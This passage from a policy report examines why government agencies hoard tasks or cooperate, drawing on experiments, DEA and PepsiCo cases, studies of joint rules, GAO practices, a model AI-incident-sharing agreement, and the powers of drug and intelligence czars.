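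Herrera and colleagues checked whether the results held when they changed the model. Turf wars still appeared when the prize was fixed, such as a promotion to a particular post, and they appeared at lower levels of productivity, because an agent could then win a substantial prize with little output. They also appeared when neither agent knew how able the other was. The pattern did change with how the agents' work combined. The most productive agents share when agents achieve more together than the sum of what each could do alone, but they may be the ones who refuse when agents get in one another's way.

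### The laboratory test

Turf wars are hard to observe because an agency that quietly leaves others out of a project has no reason to record it. Herrera and colleagues therefore tested the model on 192 people in a laboratory at Columbia University in 2013. Participants played in pairs for 60 rounds, with a new anonymous partner drawn at random each round from a group of eight. The instructions used neutral words. Each person was paid for one randomly chosen round and earned about $23 on average, including a show-up fee.

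In the numerical example above, a bigger prize also increases the total reward. The experiment instead held the total reward constant and varied only how much of it depended on the competition, which was 15, 50, 80 or 95 percent. The partner's productivity was always 0.95, and the first player's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The model predicted a turf war in only one of the twelve combinations, where the first player's productivity was 0.75 and the competition decided 95 percent of the reward.

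In that combination, first players kept the task 84 percent of the time. With the same productivity and a smaller prize, they kept it at most 8 percent of the time. First players who were less or more productive kept it at most 9 percent of the time, whatever the prize. Competition also encouraged effort, as managers hope it will. At least 89 percent of players made an effort when it was worthwhile according to the model, compared with at most 48 percent when it was not.

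Pairs in that combination earned 31 percent of the most that any pair in the experiment could earn. Herrera and colleagues compare this with 89 percent in the rounds where the model predicted collaboration, but that comparison exaggerates the damage from hoarding because many of those rounds had more productive first players. If the same pairs had shared the task and both worked, they would have earned about 73 percent, so they lost more than half of what they could have earned. When competition decided at least half of the reward, they even earned less than pairs with a less productive first player.

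These results are very close to the theory, but the hoarding comes from a single combination of numbers. The experiment also divided the prize in proportion to each player's chance of winning, whereas the model gives all of it to one winner. A cautious official might hoard more when sharing means gambling on the whole prize, so the laboratory may understate the problem. On the other hand, departments can bargain, build a reputation and complain to a boss, and the players could not. The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives as the model predicts, but the evidence on whether departments face incentives this strong consists of cases.

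### Drug agents and restaurant chains

The clearest case is the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in the 1970s. The DEA gave its regional offices "buy money", the cash that agents use to purchase drugs from dealers and build a case against them. Regions competed for this money based on their previous arrests, and more important arrests earned more. Wilson, who had consulted for the agency, described the effects in *The Investigators* (1978).

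Drug networks crossed regional boundaries. One organisation might bring heroin from Mexico to Detroit, cut it there and send it on to Boston or New York, which gave six regions an interest in the case. The sensible approach was to pool leads and informants and build one large case, but a region that shared an informant risked losing credit for the arrest, and with it some of next year's money. Regions therefore kept leads to themselves and tended to catch street dealers, even though most agents preferred bigger cases.

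The DEA responded with task forces that brought several regions together for a particular investigation, but it didn't change the reward system. The task forces often just moved the conflict elsewhere. Regional offices were reluctant to lend their best agents, and it was hard to decide who deserved credit for a success.

Rivalry among the Justice Department's agencies was still a problem in the 1990s. In November 1993 the department assigned FBI director Louis Freeh to end duplication among four of them. Senior officials in rival agencies complained that a fox was guarding the chicken coop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Law Enforcement Bastions Slowly Settle Turf Wars* (1994). In the model's terms, a coordinator who also competes for the prize can use the position to win it, or at least the others will expect that.

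Turf conflicts also occur in companies. When PepsiCo owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC, it ran them as separate, competing divisions that reported directly to the chief executive. Their managers rarely talked to one another for fear of giving away trade secrets. The chains often failed to coordinate their purchasing, property and data management, and the company missed out on an estimated $100 million a year in savings as a result. PepsiCo eventually spun them off into a new company, Tricon Global Restaurants, which created shared divisions for purchasing and information.

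This case shows that having a single boss does not always solve the problem. PepsiCo's chief executive had the authority to order the chains to buy their flour together, but had also set up the competition that made them unwilling to, and could not easily see what each chain was keeping from the others. Putting rivals in the same organisation can even make things worse, because they then compete for the same promotions. Herrera and colleagues point out that the operations and analysis branches of the Central Intelligence Agency have historically been fierce rivals.

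Herrera and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and nobody measured how much the regions or the restaurant managers valued the prize. The DEA case fits the model closely because it had a divisible task, a reward for individual results and partners who could help. PepsiCo fits less well because managers there were protecting information that could help a competitor even without a joint project.

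In the model, a smaller prize reduces both hoarding and effort. If the DEA had stopped rewarding arrests, for example, its regions would have had less reason to hoard leads but also less reason to look for them. Herrera and colleagues suggest instead that a leader could set a minimum level of performance and give the prize to nobody if the agents fall short. An agent working alone might miss the target, so it has a reason to share. A company does something similar when it threatens to fill a senior post with an outsider. The researchers concede that some agents would give up.

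### Withholding information from a rival

An agency can formally share a task and still withhold information its partner needs. In *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition*, Tai models two agencies that depend on one superior for support, such as money or staff. The superior wants to give more support to the more capable agency but can't observe capability directly, so she looks at what each agency produces in one period and adjusts their support in the next. She also benefits when the agencies share information with each other.

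Each agency wants the other's information, but sharing its own improves the rival's results and may lead their superior to conclude that the rival is more capable. Tai finds that cooperation is relatively easy in the last period, when there is no future allocation to lose, and more difficult in every earlier period.

In Tai's model, the prospect of future budgets makes cooperation harder, because today's results decide tomorrow's budget. A superior who reviews budgets every year based on each agency's separate results may therefore be discouraging the sharing she asks for. By contrast, people who expect to deal with each other again usually have more reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other for cheating. Both forces probably operate in a real government, and the model alone can't show which is stronger.

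Sales (2009) argues in *Share and Share Alike* that American intelligence agencies see sharing information as a threat to things they value, including their autonomy and their influence over senior policymakers. An agency that alone knows something gets to brief the president about it. The official commission of inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks blamed competition among 14 intelligence agencies for obstructing the use of what they knew, and Congress responded by creating the position of Director of National Intelligence.

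### Agencies that choose to work together

American agencies issued almost 3,000 joint rules between 1997 and 2016, although these models suggest that agencies are too protective to make rules together often unless someone forces them to. In *Executive coalition building*, Napolio (2024) found these rules by searching the government's official journal, counting only partnerships that crossed departmental lines.

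Most of these partnerships appear to have been voluntary. In a later study, *Executive Policymaking Coalitions, Veto Activation, and Collective Action Problems*, Napolio (2025) checked the laws behind a random sample of 100 joint rules with help from an administrative lawyer. Only five rested on a law that required agencies to work together.

Working together is slow because officials from two agencies must draft a text, send it up both chains of command, and meet again to work through the changes, repeating this until everyone whose approval they need is satisfied. Napolio argues that agencies accept the trouble because an alliance protects them from politicians who might overrule them.

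An alliance between agencies might persuade the president that a rule is worthwhile. Two agencies would be unlikely to go to the trouble of working together on a pointless rule, so their cooperation is evidence in its favour. If the president is going to be angry whatever they do, the alliance works instead as insurance, because he has to spread the punishment across several agencies. In 2020, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency wrote joint guidelines for reopening the economy during the pandemic. They recommended a much slower return to normal than President Trump wanted. He did not adopt them in full, but his plan moved in their direction.

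The theory implies that agencies are most likely to ally when they agree with each other and disagree with the president. Napolio tested this on 32 agencies, which make 496 possible pairs, over four presidential terms from 1997 to 2012. He used published estimates of where each agency and president stood on the left-right spectrum. Pairs whose members were close to each other but far from the president issued at least one joint rule in 30 percent of terms, significantly more often than any other group.

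He then compared each pair with itself over time, which controls for anything permanent about the two agencies, such as a long history of working together. When a pair was unusually far from the president, a typical increase in agreement between the agencies raised the chance of a joint rule from about 25 to 33 percent. When both were close to the president, agreement did not make a joint rule more likely. That is hard to explain if agencies work together only to produce better rules, which should be just as useful under a friendly president.

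Alliances also seem to work. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews draft rules for the White House, asked for changes to joint rules about 13.5 percentage points less often than to rules from a single agency. It was most lenient towards alliances whose members disagreed moderately with the president, and it almost always asked for changes when they disagreed strongly. This fits the idea that an alliance can persuade a doubtful president but not a hostile one. But part of the difference may simply be that joint drafts are better and need fewer corrections. One official told Napolio that joint policies were better because each agency learned from the other's experts.

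The 2025 study applies the same reasoning to Congress. Each agency usually answers to one committee in the House and one in the Senate. If two agencies with different committees issue a rule together, a bill to overturn it may have to get through four committees, any of which can stop it. Each committee may also leave investigating to the others. Agencies should therefore prefer partners that answer to different committees, even though agencies that share committees tend to work on similar subjects and might seem more natural partners.

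Napolio found that from 1995 to 2018, about 11 percent of agency pairs overseen by different committees issued a joint rule in a given year, compared with 3.6 percent of pairs overseen by the same committees. After he allowed for other differences, the gap was between four and eight percentage points. But only 5 percent of his observations involved pairs with the same committees, so the comparison relies on a small number of agencies. He also found that pairs were two to four percentage points more likely to ally when doing so widened the political differences among the committees overseeing each agency.

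Both studies measure whether agencies issued a rule together, regardless of its importance. Neither tests whether joint rules are better for the public. A large total also doesn't prove that cooperation is normal, since only about 12 percent of possible pairs issued a joint rule in a typical presidential term from 2005 to 2016. Many of the other pairs had no reason to, because no pair without a law in common ever formed an alliance, but the figure is also consistent with a good deal of hoarding.

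### When agencies hoard and when they ally

Wilson's account helps reconcile these findings. An agency that wants to control its own field has to worry about rivals who might take its work and politicians who might overrule it. It can protect itself from rivals by keeping them out, but it may be safer from politicians if it has an ally, so the same agency could do both at once.

Whether an agency shares a task or hoards it depends largely on how its superiors hand out rewards. Hoarding is likely when they judge agencies against one another, only one agency can get the credit, and this year's results decide next year's money. The DEA's regions faced all three conditions. Hoarding is most likely when the agency holding the task could just about manage alone and a capable partner is available. Unfortunately, agencies also lose a good deal by not sharing in those cases.

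A joint rule creates fewer of these problems because both agencies sign it and each keeps its own legal powers, so neither has to gain at the other's expense. If they also want roughly the same policy, they give up less by drafting it together. A shared opponent gives them a reason to cooperate. Nobody has tested the turf war model and the alliance theory on the same agencies, so combining them this way is only a reasonable guess.

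Agencies ally most readily to protect a policy that the president dislikes, but a president who creates a committee usually wants them to serve a policy of his own. He therefore can't count on the alliances they form by themselves. He has more control over rewards than over those alliances, and could start by judging committee members partly on what they produce together.

Agencies can also defend their turf by forming alliances. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which both build dams, once competed to develop the Missouri Valley. They eventually agreed to divide the work. According to Ellison, their agreements protected each agency's main tasks and made it harder to create another water agency. Departments that already handle parts of AI policy could likewise cooperate to keep a new AI office from taking any of it.

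## Duties, agreements and named leads

Agencies left to themselves choose the allies that suit them, which may not be the ones a problem needs. A legislature or a president can oblige departments to deal with one another without merging them. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, describes US law as it stood in 2012 and sorts the American ways of doing this into duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and coordination by the president. Freeman had worked in the White House in 2009 and 2010 on several of the initiatives the paper discusses, so she helped to produce some of the successes it reports.

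### Duties to consult and to answer

Optional consultation is the weakest kind. Under the federal pesticide law, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies before it registers a product, but it could probably have consulted them without that provision.

A stronger duty makes an agency ask for advice before it acts but leaves it free to ignore the answer. This takes staff time on both sides, and a reluctant agency can comply by asking after it has made up its mind. The government's ocean scientists had a chance to raise concerns about environmental harm in the Gulf of Mexico, but it came too late to matter because the Minerals Management Service, which approved offshore drilling, had apparently already made its decisions there.

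Consultation works better when ignoring the advice is risky. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency planning a major project must ask the federal wildlife agencies whether the project is likely to jeopardise a protected species. The agency still formally makes the decision, but it could face penalties or lose in court if it disregards the advice. The Supreme Court recognised in 1997 that the advice has a "powerful coercive effect".

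Congress can also require an agency to answer other departments' comments in writing. Before the EPA issues pesticide regulations, it must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA has to publish their comments and its response with the final rule. It doesn't have to change the rule, but a judge may later examine its reasons. The EPA could still satisfy this duty with a carefully worded paragraph rejecting every comment, and the departments can avoid commenting by letting the 30 days pass.

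Hydropower licensing goes further by making other agencies' advice the default. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses dams, can reject their recommendations only if it finds that following them would conflict with the law, and it must publish its supporting findings. Freeman and Rossi think this turns one agency's decision into something like a negotiation. The strictest duty requires another agency's consent, as when the Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement before issuing rules on coal mining waste. That duty is hard to evade, but it gives the EPA a veto, and negotiating for its consent can be slow and expensive.

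### Agreements that nobody can enforce

The most common tool may be the memorandum of understanding, a written agreement in which agencies divide up work or promise to share information. Most are under ten pages. In a 1954 memorandum, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would take action against a company over its prescription drug advertising.

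Agreements between agencies are fairly easy to sign and change, but courts generally can't enforce them, so a reluctant agency can sign one and do nothing. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The next year, the department and eight other agencies signed an agreement confirming Energy as the lead. The agreement had little effect, and developers still had to go from one agency to the next.

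In 2009, after months of negotiation involving the White House, nine agencies signed a new agreement. They promised to review each project together, on a clear timetable and with a single file of evidence. They moved the lead for projects on federal land from the Energy Department to the Interior and Agriculture Departments, which manage much of that land. They made the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission the new lead for all other applications. Freeman and Rossi present this as an improvement but give no figures showing that permits came faster.

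Other agreements fail without anyone replacing them. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Agriculture's rural development offices agreed in 2000 to work together on rural lending. The agreement expired in 2003, and GAO found no sign that the agencies had carried it out while it was in force.

### Joint rules

Agencies that issue a joint rule usually agree on a single text. They have to publish a draft and take public comments, and the final rule binds the companies it covers. To change it, the agencies must go through the same procedure again, unless Congress steps in. This makes a joint rule more durable than an agreement, but also more work. In 2010, federal agencies issued 3,572 rules, of which 139 were joint.

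The article's main example is a rule on cars. In 2009 manufacturers faced three sets of standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, the EPA was about to regulate greenhouse gases in grams per mile, and California had its own greenhouse gas standards, which 13 other states had adopted. President Obama announced that the two federal agencies would set their standards together.

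NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of meeting the standard, as some European makers of high-performance cars had done for years, but the EPA could not. So the agencies gave small-volume manufacturers an alternative way to comply. They also agreed on common testing and reporting. California accepted compliance with the federal standards as compliance with its own, so manufacturers could build one fleet for the whole country.

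Staff from NHTSA and EPA met regularly, often daily, and formed joint technical teams. NHTSA revised parts of its computer model using EPA research, which is good evidence that the joint work changed what the agency did. Federal auditors concluded that each agency had significant input into both sets of standards.

Two agencies can sign a joint rule without sharing the work. A reluctant agency can let its partner write the rule, or a powerful one can dominate the drafting. Freeman and Rossi concede that the result may then be much the same as if Congress had put one agency in charge. They also say that when agencies are in serious conflict, joint policymaking needs someone with the authority to settle disputes. EPA and NHTSA had an easier task than many agencies would, since they regulated the same vehicles and both stood to gain from a common system.

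### Orders from the president

A president can tell executive agencies to use any of these tools, even when Congress has not required it, though he has less control over independent commissions. His orders usually name a product and a deadline. In February 2010, for example, Obama told several agencies to develop a strategy for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, and their task force delivered its report that year.

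A presidential order uses up some of the president's political capital, and the agencies remain responsible for carrying it out. They can deliver a report on time and then go on as before. A body the president sets up may also end with his term. In 1978 President Carter created a Regulatory Council to keep agencies' rules from conflicting, and it disbanded after Ronald Reagan took office.

### Rival agencies and blurred responsibility

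The car rule involved two agencies with a common goal. In *The More the Merrier*, a response to Freeman and Rossi, Biber pointed out that agencies can also relate in other ways. One agency may lobby another to take its concerns seriously, as wildlife agencies have done over dams. It may also compete with the other agency or hold a veto over its decisions.

Different relationships between agencies create different risks. An interest group that wants to stop a project has to win over only one agency if that agency holds a veto, but has to win over both if either can go ahead alone. Advice about coordination therefore depends on how the agencies already relate to each other, and the same tool may help in one case and do harm in another.

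Biber also argued that scholars had paid too much attention to outside pressure from Congress, the courts and the White House, and too little to what happens inside agencies. A White House official with limited time needs to know which agencies will keep cooperating after the first order and which need watching. Biber thought this would depend on things like an agency's dominant profession and its staff's sense of mission, but he was calling for research on the question, not reporting results. Part of the answer comes from the later evidence that agencies ally most readily when they agree with each other and disagree with the president.

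Congress can also order agencies to coordinate without giving the president a role. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, assembled what she describes as the largest collection to date of statutes and legislative history on such requirements. Most of these laws require coordination but give the agencies Congress favours considerable freedom to decide how it will work. One motive is to limit the White House's political influence over how agencies carry out the law.

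Shah warns that when Congress orders departments to coordinate, it may "muddy lines of executive accountability". For example, Congress might order two departments to write rules on AI in hospitals and put one of them in charge. If the rules fail, the president can say that he didn't direct the work, and each department can blame the other. Shah proposes that the president oversee the coordination or, preferably, have a role before it begins.

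Freeman and Rossi are more optimistic about accountability because agencies that work closely together can monitor one another on Congress's behalf. But an agency that notices its partner failing may keep quiet, especially if the two share the blame. How much Shah's objection matters also depends on who should be in control. The 2014 job-training law's duty to cooperate is likely to last because no president can cancel it. People who want the president to run the executive branch may see that as a defect, while those who expect him to neglect the law will see it as protection.

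### GAO's eight practices

A legal duty to cooperate gives little guidance on how to run the joint work. American agencies can use GAO's 2023 list of eight practices for that. The table condenses the several questions that accompany each practice.

| Practice | What members should ask |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | What do we want to achieve, soon and in the long term? |
| Ensure accountability | How will we track progress and reward people for cooperating? |
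| Bridge organisational cultures | How will we build trust, and do we use the same definitions? |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Who leads, and how will leadership last? |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does what, and how do we make decisions? |
| Include relevant participants | Do we have the right departments and the right people from them? |
| Leverage resources and information | Where will staff and money come from, and how will we share data? |
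| Develop and update written guidance and agreements | Have we written down what we agreed, and how will we keep it current? |

Agencies neglect some of these practices, even though they sound obvious. The Department of Energy's office for cleaning up nuclear waste had no common definition of "research and development". Its 16 sites interpreted the term differently, so the office couldn't be sure they were reporting the same thing. According to GAO's 2012 review, the right agencies attended a disaster recovery group, but they did not always send officials senior enough to solve the problems the group found.

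The practice on accountability is the most relevant to turf disputes. When the Department of Agriculture was preparing to take over an animal disease laboratory from the Department of Homeland Security, it added a successful transfer to the performance standards for its own leaders and staff. This gave them a personal reason to make the joint work succeed.

The list began with GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2005), which reviewed three federal collaborations, on public health goals, wildfires, and health care for soldiers and veterans. GAO revised the list in 2012 after analysing 45 of its own reports and interviewing 13 experts. For the 2023 version, GAO reviewed recent research and interviewed nine specialists and six senior executives who had won a presidential award. It asked the executives to validate and update the 2012 list, then showed the new draft to everyone it had interviewed.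 The biggest change was to split the practice on outcomes and accountability into two.

This method works well for collecting experienced people's advice, but without a comparison group it can't show which parts of the advice work. The executives were successful people commenting on an existing list. GAO also drew its examples from audits that discussed collaboration or had applied earlier versions of the practices. If auditors fault an agency for lacking a common definition because the list recommends one, their report isn't independent evidence that common definitions matter.

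A better test would be to choose a set of new bodies, record which practices each follows in its first year, and check years later what their members have done differently. Until someone does that, the list is best treated as sensible advice, and some of it addresses failures that auditors have documented.

### One lead or several?

GAO's first question on leadership is whether the group has identified a lead agency or individual. In the German working groups, however, a single lead was associated with negative coordination, and a shared lead with joint bargaining. An institution that followed GAO's advice might therefore get the kind of committee the German researchers found disappointing.

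GAO accepts either a single lead or shared leadership. It says one leader makes accountability clearer and decisions faster, while shared leadership can win more support from the members. If agencies share the lead, they should agree on who is responsible for what.

Under American plans for an influenza pandemic, the Department of Health and Human Services was to lead on public health and the Department of Homeland Security on matters such as borders. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office found it unclear how this would work and recommended that the departments run exercises to test it. They had not done so when the H1N1 pandemic began in 2009, and they failed to coordinate what they told state and local governments.

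Leading a group involves two jobs, and separating them resolves much of the remaining disagreement. One is managing the process, which means calling meetings, keeping the timetable and making sure disputes reach someone who can settle them. The other is controlling the content, especially the first draft. GAO's reasons for a single lead mostly concern the process. The German ministries that led alone also wrote the drafts, and negative coordination starts at that stage. A group could avoid both problems by having one person manage the process and several departments write the text.

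Five cases give this idea a rough test.

| Case | Who ran the process | Who wrote the content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German climate adaptation plan | Environment ministry | Environment ministry drafted; the others added their own projects | A list without priorities |
| American pandemic plans | Two departments, with unclear roles | Each department, in its own field | Poorly coordinated announcements |
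| Power lines, 2006 agreement | Department of Energy | Each agency reviewed projects separately | Little change |
| Car standards | A White House office pushed the work forward | Joint teams from both agencies | Joint standards |
| Job-training rules | A committee of career officials | Joint working groups | Joint regulations and a common way to measure performance |

The two groups that produced joint rules had someone to keep the work moving and several departments to do the drafting. The climate group and the power-line agencies had a clear lead but no joint drafting, which suggests that putting someone in charge of the process is not enough by itself. Pressure from above doesn't explain the difference, because the German cabinet had asked for the climate plan and Congress had ordered coordination on power lines.

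Still, five cases that researchers or auditors happened to document can't establish a rule. The second power-line agreement changed the lead, the timetable and the method of review at once, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show which change mattered. The two jobs also overlap in practice. Whoever sets the agenda can leave an option off it, and a short deadline favours the department that already has a draft. Separating them is worth trying, but it works only if the other departments can add items to the agenda and take a dispute elsewhere.

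### A model agreement on AI incidents

Suppose the digital ministry from the ten-point example gives up on a binding rule for now and settles for an agreement with Health, Finance and Transport to share reports of AI incidents. The details are invented.

1. Owner: The digital ministry's director of incident reporting calls the meetings, keeps the timetable and publishes progress every three months. Any department may add an item to the agenda. Each department supplies one drafter, and the four write all joint documents together.
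2. Deadline: The departments publish a common reporting form by 30 June and a joint analysis of incidents by 31 December. With the analysis, each department states what it has changed as a result.
3. Information: An incident is any event in which an AI system may have contributed to an injury or to a loss of more than €100,000. Within three working days of receiving a report of one, a department tells the others which system was involved, what happened and whether the system is still in use. A department that withholds any of this gives its reason in writing.
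4. Money: The digital ministry pays €2 million a year for the database. Each of the other departments pays for one full-time analyst on its own staff.
5. Escalation: Any department may refer a dispute to the four deputy ministers. If they don't settle it within ten working days, the head of the prime minister's office decides within five more. The departments keep sharing reports in the meantime.

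The first clause makes one official responsible for the process, which prevents the confusion of the pandemic plans. It also stops that official's ministry from writing the text alone, which would invite negative coordination.

The deadline is meant to stop the agreement from lapsing unused, as the rural lending agreement apparently did. Because departments could meet the deadline by producing a document and changing nothing, the clause also calls for each department to report what it changed. Departments may list changes they had already planned, so the director should collect their existing plans at the start and compare the reported changes against them.

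The shared definition in the third clause avoids the problem at the nuclear sites, where everyone reported something different. The time limit and the written reason make it harder for a department to withhold information unnoticed. The three days start when a report arrives, because otherwise a department could delay indefinitely by never confirming the incident.

The fourth clause prevents the departments from agreeing to unfunded work. Lack of funding was one reason the German climate plan mostly listed existing projects. An American version would need a lawyer's advice. GAO explained in 2012 that agencies generally could not pool money or other support for an interagency committee unless a law allowed it, although one agency with a primary interest in the work could pay for all of it.

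The last clause prevents one department from blocking the others by refusing to agree. Because sharing continues during a dispute, a department gains little by dragging it out. But the clause requires someone with real authority over all four ministries, which Germany's departmental principle would make difficult. Where such a person exists, departments might seldom need the clause, since officials who know someone else will decide within three weeks have a good reason to settle first.

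## Czars and central offices: which powers matter

Departments that sign an agreement still need someone to settle disputes the agreement doesn't cover. Heads of government rarely have time to do this, so they often leave it to a czar.

### Who counts as a czar

"Czar" is not an official title, and there is no official list of people who have held it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining the History and Legality of Executive Branch Czars*. The nickname dates back to at least 1942, when a newspaper cartoon showed President Roosevelt's czars of prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit. Recent AI czars include David Sacks and Jay Clayton.

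*The President's czars* (Sollenberger and Rozell, 2012) defines "czar" narrowly. According to a review of the book, Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars*, it counts only executive officials whom the Senate has not confirmed and who have "final decision-making authority" over policies, budgets or rules. This excludes advisers, who lack that authority, and most Senate-confirmed officials. The exception is a confirmed official to whom the president gives duties that no statute authorises. By this test, Presidents Ford and Carter appointed no czars.

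*Czars in the White House* (Vaughn and Villalobos, 2015) counts more people as czars. It gives a whole chapter to the drug czar, whose post requires Senate confirmation. Broad definitions can produce high totals. A Cengage textbook page counts more than 30 czars under George W. Bush and 38 in Barack Obama's first 15 months.

The definitions differ because the researchers ask different questions. Sollenberger and Rozell ask whether presidents are evading the Senate, so confirmation is crucial to them. Vaughn and Villalobos study czars as a way of managing the government. A broad definition is better for finding out which powers matter because it covers czars with and without legal powers.

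### Six powers

The table lists the powers a coordinator may hold, roughly from weakest to strongest. A power counts as stronger if it makes it harder for a department that disagrees to proceed anyway.

| Power | What the coordinator can do | How a department can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Convening meetings | Bring departments together and set the agenda | Send a junior official, or agree and do nothing |
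| Access to the leader | Ask the leader to give an order | Wait until the leader is busy with something else |
| Information rights | Require plans, data and progress reports | Report late or vaguely |
| Budget certification | Declare a budget request inadequate | Submit the request anyway |
| Control of money or staff | Give, move or withhold them | Appeal to the leader or the legislature |
| Clearance power | Stop a decision until the coordinator approves it | Appeal to the leader, or act in a way that needs no approval |

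Access to the president is the hardest power to rank. Most disputes are too small to take to a president, so access is usually worth little more than the right to call a meeting. But it can matter more than all the other powers combined when the president cares about the subject.

Clearance comes last because the department can't proceed until the coordinator agrees. But clearance can only stop things, so a coordinator who wants a department to start something will usually have more success using money.

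### The drug czar

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988. The office coordinates 19 federal agencies and oversees a drug budget of $44 billion, according to ONDCP's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026). It has 72 staff, and the budget it oversees is about 2,000 times what it spends on its own operations.

The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy writes a national strategy and certifies agencies' drug budgets. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) describes the procedure. By July 1 each year, the director tells departments which drug programmes to fund. Agencies send him their draft requests in the summer, and he replies in writing with any changes needed to make them adequate. In the autumn, departments send their requests to him and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's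 budget. The director then certifies or "decertifies" each request, and sends any decertification to Congress.

GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999) followed four agencies through the 1999 budget procedure. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Previous year's drug budget | Autumn request | Extra that ONDCP sought from OMB | President's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
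| Drug Enforcement Administration | about 1,200 | about 1,300 | 30 | about 1,250 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 773 | 160 | 673 |
| Substance abuse agency (Health and Human Services) | about 1,300 | about 1,400, later raised by 192 | 200 | about 1,360 |
| Department of Defense | 848 | 809 | 141 | 883 |

The Defense Department openly refused when the director told it to add $141 million to its budget, mainly for work against cocaine in the Andes. By law, department heads had to follow such recommendations before sending their budgets to OMB, but the Secretary of Defense replied that the amounts were excessive. In November 1997 the director decertified the budget, informed key officials in the administration and Congress, and appealed to OMB. The next month the Pentagon agreed to add money, and three of the four programmes the director had named ended up with about $75 million more, just over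 half of what he had asked for.

The threat of decertification was enough to get Health and Human Services to request more money. The drug czar drafted a letter decertifying the substance abuse agency's budget and asking for at least $450 million more, mostly for drug treatment. After two meetings, the department raised its request by $192 million, which agency officials described as an unusual concession. OMB then kept the new treatment money but cut other parts of the agency's budget, so the final figure was slightly below the department's original request.

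Customs fared worse. OMB cut its request by $100 million despite the director's appeal, although it provided some extra money for ports and borders. GAO concluded that certification had not increased the president's proposed budget for three of the four agencies.

As of 2011, the Pentagon's budget was the only one that a drug czar had ever decertified. ONDCP officials told GAO that the power still mattered because it gave them leverage, and the health department's concession supports that claim. But an office may also rarely use a power because it expects to lose. Late guidance weakened the office too. Of the six agencies GAO asked, three said ONDCP's instructions had arrived after they had finished drafting their budgets. Five said the instructions were not the only influence on their priorities, and most of those five cited OMB or their own department.

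Five of the six still called the procedure at least somewhat effective at identifying priorities. They may have been polite because the office reviews their budgets. Identifying priorities is also a fairly limited achievement, since a department can know exactly what the drug czar wants and fund something else.

The office has at times tried to use a power it didn't have. In 1993 GAO reported that the office had threatened to withhold clearance of the health department's drug surveys to make the department comply with its requests. GAO objected that the 1988 law gave the office no such role.

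The drug czar's standing has also varied with presidents. The czar sat in the Cabinet from 1993 to 2009, including during the fight with the Pentagon, but Obama and later presidents left the position out, according to Sacco and Finklea (2021), in *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*. The Congressional Research Service found that the office's staff and operating budget fell every year from 2010 to 2018, when it had 65 employees. The office produced no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the law required one every year. By August 2021 it had gone more than four years without a Senate-confirmed director. Sacco and Finklea called the extent of its influence on other agencies "unclear".

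The office also hands out grants, which gives it some control of money. Most of the grants support task forces of federal, state and local police in areas with heavy drug trafficking. In ONDCP's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026), the administration proposed moving the grants to the Justice and health departments, which would cut the office's funds from $464 million to $22 million. The stated aim is to let the office concentrate on coordination, but the move might make coordination harder, because other agencies have less reason to listen to a coordinator with no grants to offer.

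None of this shows whether the office reduced drug use. More than 100,000 Americans a year died of overdoses from 2021 to 2023, according to GAO (2025), but deaths might have risen similarly under a well-coordinated government because the drugs became deadlier.

### The Director of National Intelligence

Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence much more control over money than the head of the CIA had when he coordinated the intelligence agencies before 2004. The CIA head could move funds between the other agencies only if those affected didn't object. The director must consult them and get OMB's approval, but they can't veto the transfer. He can also withhold funds from an agency that ignores his priorities, because OMB releases the agencies' money as he directs. If a department's finance chief refuses to follow his spending instructions, the director must tell Congress.

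These powers look close to the top of the ranking, but they have been weaker in practice. The main obstacle was the Department of Defense, which controlled an estimated 85 percent of intelligence spending before the reform and kept most of the big agencies afterwards. *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, says the new director's influence over the Pentagon's intelligence spending was generally seen as greater than his predecessor's but not necessarily different in kind.

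Congress had protected the departments in the same law. Section 1018 requires the president to issue guidelines so that the director's work "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. By the end of 2011, no president had issued them. Some observers thought this was because no director had pushed hard enough to make the Pentagon ask for protection.

Mike McConnell, the second director of national intelligence, complained in 2007 that he lacked direct authority over almost every agency he was supposed to lead, because each belonged to another department. In 2008 he got a revised presidential order that set out the agencies' roles more clearly. His successor, Dennis Blair, resigned in 2010 after 16 months, which some took as a sign that the job was unworkable. The next director, James Clapper, wanted to submit the intelligence budget separately from the Pentagon's.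 House members expressed concern, and he had not done it by late 2011.

The House Intelligence Committee gave a different explanation, saying it was disappointed that the director had not made more use of his existing powers. Both explanations may be right. A director who withholds money from the NSA starts a fight with the Secretary of Defense and needs the president's support to win. The 2004 law strengthened the director's position but could not guarantee that support.

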